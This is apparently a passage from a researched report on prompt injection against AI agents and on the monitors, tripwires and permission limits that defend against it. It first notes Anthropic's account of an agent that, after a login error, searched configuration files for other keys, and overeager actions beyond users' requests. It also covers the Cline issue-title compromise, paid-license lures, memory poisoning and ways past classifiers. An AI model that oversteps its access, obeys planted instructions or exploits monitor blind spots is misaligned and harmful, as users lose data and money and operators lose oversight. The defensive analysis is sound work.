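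The altered version was available for about eight hours and also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, without users' consent. Users downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw. A criminal with the same token could have published malware.

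A checker that compared each action with the maintainers' request would have had good reason to block the installation, since sorting an issue doesn't require new software. But a monitor that looks for injections only in tool results would have missed the injection, because the issue's title arrived in the prompt, where the operator's own instructions go. Claude for Chrome had a related weakness. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how another browser extension could forge a user's click and start one of Claude's built-in tasks, such as reading Gmail, so a check against the user's request would have relied on a request the user never made.

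### Attacks with no known victim

Criminals have started planting instructions for agents on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes two such campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, hidden text on a fake documentation page for a Python library told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 license key to fix an error, and explained how to send the money to a cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tried the page on its own agent with 26 different models, and four of them paid. Mascellino doesn't mention any agent outside this test that paid.

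An injection can also come from a company the user has chosen to deal with. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned instructions in response to some queries around the start of December 2026, requesting that AI agents report the computer's login name and IP address, as well as their task and operating instructions. A developer noticed because ordinary queries began to fail after about an hour. He repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, and found that the responses came from Alibaba's own domain. The company said it had been trying to identify automated abuse and would stop returning such requests as prompts. It hasn't said whether any agent sent the data.

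Attackers can also use an AI tool without injecting instructions. The hackers who stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used one of its internal AI tools. But Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes an engineer's infected computer and stolen credentials and does not mention injected instructions.

### Demonstrations, and hijacks that outlast a session

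Researchers have shown that many more attacks are possible than the known incidents suggest. In June 2026 the security company Tenet planted commands in error reports sent to Sentry, a service that developers use to track crashes. The attack could start when a developer asked a coding agent to fix the latest errors. Muncaster (2026) reports in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that the attack worked 85% of the time across popular agents, even when they were prompted to ignore untrusted data.

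In a 2025 demonstration, security researcher Johann Rehberger planted text that hijacked GitHub Copilot and made it add a line to a project's configuration file. The line turned off the prompts that ask a developer to approve commands, and Copilot could add it without asking. Every later command then ran without approval, including in new sessions, until someone changed the setting back. Rehberger reported the flaw in June, and Microsoft fixed it in August.

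Planted text can also persist in an agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a hypothetical scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page with hidden text that names a fake emergency travel service. It stores this as a fact and recommends the service a month later, when the user's flight is canceled. TechRadar also reports that researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

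These attacks are hard to detect with a monitor that examines one run at a time, because the injection happens in one run and the hijacked action in a later one, where the planted claim appears as the assistant's own memory. To trace the claim back to the injection, the operator has to store the source of every memory. Forcepoint recommends doing this and asking the user to confirm any new memory that contradicts an old one.

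### Why incidents can't give a miss rate

A monitor's miss rate is the number of hijacks it missed divided by all hijacks. Neither number is known, because incident lists include only hijacks that somebody noticed. The Cline attacker changed the issue's title within minutes and later lost or deleted the account. Bargury could recover the original title because GitHub activity is public, but company inboxes have no public archive. If the attacker had also not used the stolen token, there might have been only a few failed builds to investigate.

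The recorded delays are also biased. They probably make the typical delay look shorter than it is, because a hijack from 2025 or 2026 that takes three years to discover can't be among the cases yet.

Measuring a monitor's miss rate requires planting a known number of attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, did this for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The measured rate applies to those synthetic attacks, which may be easier or harder to detect than the ones criminals use.

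### What companies run while an agent works

OpenAI argues that classifiers usually miss well-developed injections because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, so it also tries to limit the damage they can do. A safeguard called Safe Url checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, OpenAI either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. The safeguard covers links as well as messages, since a web address can carry stolen data.

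OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, to ask the user before actions such as purchases and emails. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, the agent paused if the user stopped watching. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) adds that the company turned off memory at launch so that injections couldn't steal data from it.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a setup in which a separate reviewer agent decides whether Codex may take an action outside those limits, while actions inside the sandbox go ahead without review. Since September 2026, OpenAI has also monitored all tool use by GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). That system looks for any behavior that goes against the model's instructions, and the overview doesn't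 report how well it detects hijacks in particular.

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code has two layers. A probe scans each tool result before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the result looks like an injection. A second model, the classifier, then judges the agent's riskier actions before they execute. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's reasoning. Anthropic leaves these out so that they can't mislead the classifier, but this also means the classifier can't check where a detail came from. An injection like Cline's could still reach it if the operator's software put the planted text in the user's message.

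In 2025 Google described a similar mix of defenses for Gemini in Gmail and its other office products. A classifier filters suspicious content, the software removes risky links and images, and users have to confirm some actions. Chrome adds the critic model described earlier. Microsoft said the same year that it marks outside text so that its models can distinguish it from instructions, scans it with a classifier called Prompt Shields, and blocks known ways of leaking data. In June 2025, the security company Aim Labs showed that an email could get past Microsoft's injection classifier if its instructions seemed to address the human recipient. The email could then make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything.

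### What the published figures show

Anthropic and OpenAI have published most of the available numbers:

| System | Who measured it | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, early version | Anthropic | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 0.4% of harmless calls blocked |
| Same | Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% missed |
| Same | Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
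| Auto mode, after changes | Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks in real coding sessions | 7% missed, down from 12% |
| Codex Auto-review | OpenAI | Real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
| Same | OpenAI | Synthetic injections | 99.3% blocked |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Actions that require confirmation | Agent asked 91% of the time |

The 99.1% figure comes from OpenAI's alignment blog, and the 99.3% figure comes from Claw Times. If the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests, at most 0.9% of them were false alarms. If Anthropic's classifier has a false-block rate of 0.4% per action and its errors are independent, a session with 100 checked actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block.

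The 17% miss rate is based on nine missed actions, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. Those actions came from agents that were too eager to help, not from attacks, and Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for that kind of overeagerness. The 91% for ChatGPT agent also comes from a test of mistakes rather than attacks. OpenAI considers it an underestimate, and the agent asked the user almost every time before making a payment. But this safeguard relies on the model to ask, and an injection could include an instruction not to.

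Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both coding agents with 72 injection scenarios, ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, or about 2 in 2,160, so the result is little evidence that auto mode itself stops attacks. Repeating a scenario also adds less information than testing a new one. If each scenario counts once, zero successes is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 4% of scenarios.

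The same test is more informative about Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time under Auto-review. That reduction of about 69% is far below the 99.3% from OpenAI's own test. Some attacks may have achieved their goal without an action that the reviewer checks, or the synthetic injections may have been easier to catch. A competitor paid for the outside test. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, so the gap may have changed.

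Twelve days after auto mode became the default, Rehberger published a way past it. He got Claude Code to unpack an archive and run ordinary code, which then loaded a malicious file from the archive by mistake. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack worked in three or four of every five runs, depending on the version. Crosley points out that every step was reasonable by itself, which is a problem for a classifier that judges one action at a time. But the attack wasn't a hijack in the usual sense, because the agent never followed a planted instruction, as Willison (2026) acknowledges in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

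### Tripwires

A tripwire is a decoy that no legitimate task should touch, such as a file called "passwords" or a login key that grants no access. The operator sets an alarm for any attempt to open the file or use the key. Unlike the monitors above, a tripwire works without a judgment about whether an action fits the task.

The main advantage is that false alarms can be very rare. Suppose a tripwire catches only 10% of hijacks but goes off in only one in a million harmless runs. If one run in 10,000 is hijacked, the earlier formula gives a precision of about 91%, compared with 0.65% for the monitor with 98% recall. These tripwire rates are invented, but they show why a detector that misses most attacks can still be useful.

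Real agents may trigger decoys more often than that. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys, with no attacker involved. A decoy key would have caught it. The alarm would have been useful because the agent was exceeding its authority, but it wouldn't have indicated a hijack.

Tripwires work best against attacks that search widely for something to steal. They miss any hijack that uses only what the task already involves. In the email run, the agent marks one real email as read and leaves it out of a summary, so it never touches a decoy. An attacker who knows which file to take can avoid decoys too.

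The kind of decoy also affects when the alarm goes off. A decoy file can trigger it as soon as the agent opens the file, possibly before any data leaves, but a decoy key triggers it only when someone tries the key, which may be days after the run. In the Cline case, Khan received an anonymous email on February 10 claiming that the stolen credentials still worked, so the sender had probably tested them. A decoy among the tokens might have revealed the theft a week before the altered package appeared.

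### After the alarm

The best response depends on how late the alarm is and whether anyone can reverse what the agent has done:

| Response | When it still helps | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Before the next harmful action | A delay |
| Ask the user | Before the action in question executes | An interruption |
| Stop the run | While harmful actions remain | An unfinished task |
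| Undo the action | Later, if the action is reversible | Lost work |
| Revoke credentials | Until the attacker has done everything they want with them | Other jobs that use them fail |

When an alarm comes before the action executes, any response is still possible. Auto mode starts with the mildest, which is to block the action, tell the agent why, and let it look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it hands control back to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. This limits the disruption from a false alarm, but it also gives a hijacked agent several more attempts. For a bank transfer, which may be impossible to reverse, the operator should probably ask the user at the first alarm.

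Pausing is useful when the operator isn't sure what has happened, because it prevents further damage without discarding the work. But someone has to look at the paused run. An agent paused overnight might have to wait until morning, which may be fine for a coding task but not for one with a deadline.

Once a hijacked action has gone through, stopping the agent only prevents further ones, and undoing the action may not reverse all of its effects. Cline could replace its altered package, but this didn't remove OpenClaw from the computers of people who had already installed the package.

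The monitor can also block an agent's attempt to undo the effects of a hijack. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the command. Operators therefore need a way to stop programs and restore files without relying on the agent or its monitor.

Revoking credentials is the main option when the alarm comes after the run, because a stolen key remains useful to the attacker. It's easy to get wrong. Cline checked its revocation on a management page that listed no active tokens, but the page didn't show the exposed one. Trying the old token would have been a better test. Revocation also can't take back information the attacker has learned. In June, four months before the theft, Binance detected malware on one engineer's computer, replaced the machine and reset his credentials. By then the attackers had learned who his colleagues were,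 and they targeted another engineer next.

### Limiting the agent instead of detecting the hijack

With fixed permissions, which came up earlier, less depends on noticing a hijack in time. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known example. It works in four steps:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
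2. A separate interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
3. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, it passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the data against fixed rules. One rule might allow the agent to send a file only to people who already have access to it.

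For the email run, the program would fetch the unread messages, have the second model judge whether each is urgent, and list the urgent ones. The program contains no call that marks an email as read, and the marketing email can't add one. The attacker might still be able to hide the contract, depending on how the first model writes the program. If the second model judges each email separately, the planted text can affect only how it classifies the marketing email. If the second model receives the whole inbox at once, the text could cause it to leave out the contract.

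CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without them. They cover which actions the agent takes and where data can go, but not whether an answer is true. Like other fixed permissions, CaMeL also has trouble with the to-do list. A detector lets the agent attempt such tasks but will miss some attacks.

Simpler limits would have helped Cline. Khan recommended removing the issue-sorting agent's ability to run shell commands or change files, since it needed only to read files and use a few GitHub functions. In 2025 Meta proposed a rule that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with outsiders. Cline's agent had all three, although the second wasn't obvious because its maintainers had given it only limited GitHub permissions.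 It could still reach the publishing tokens through the shared cache.
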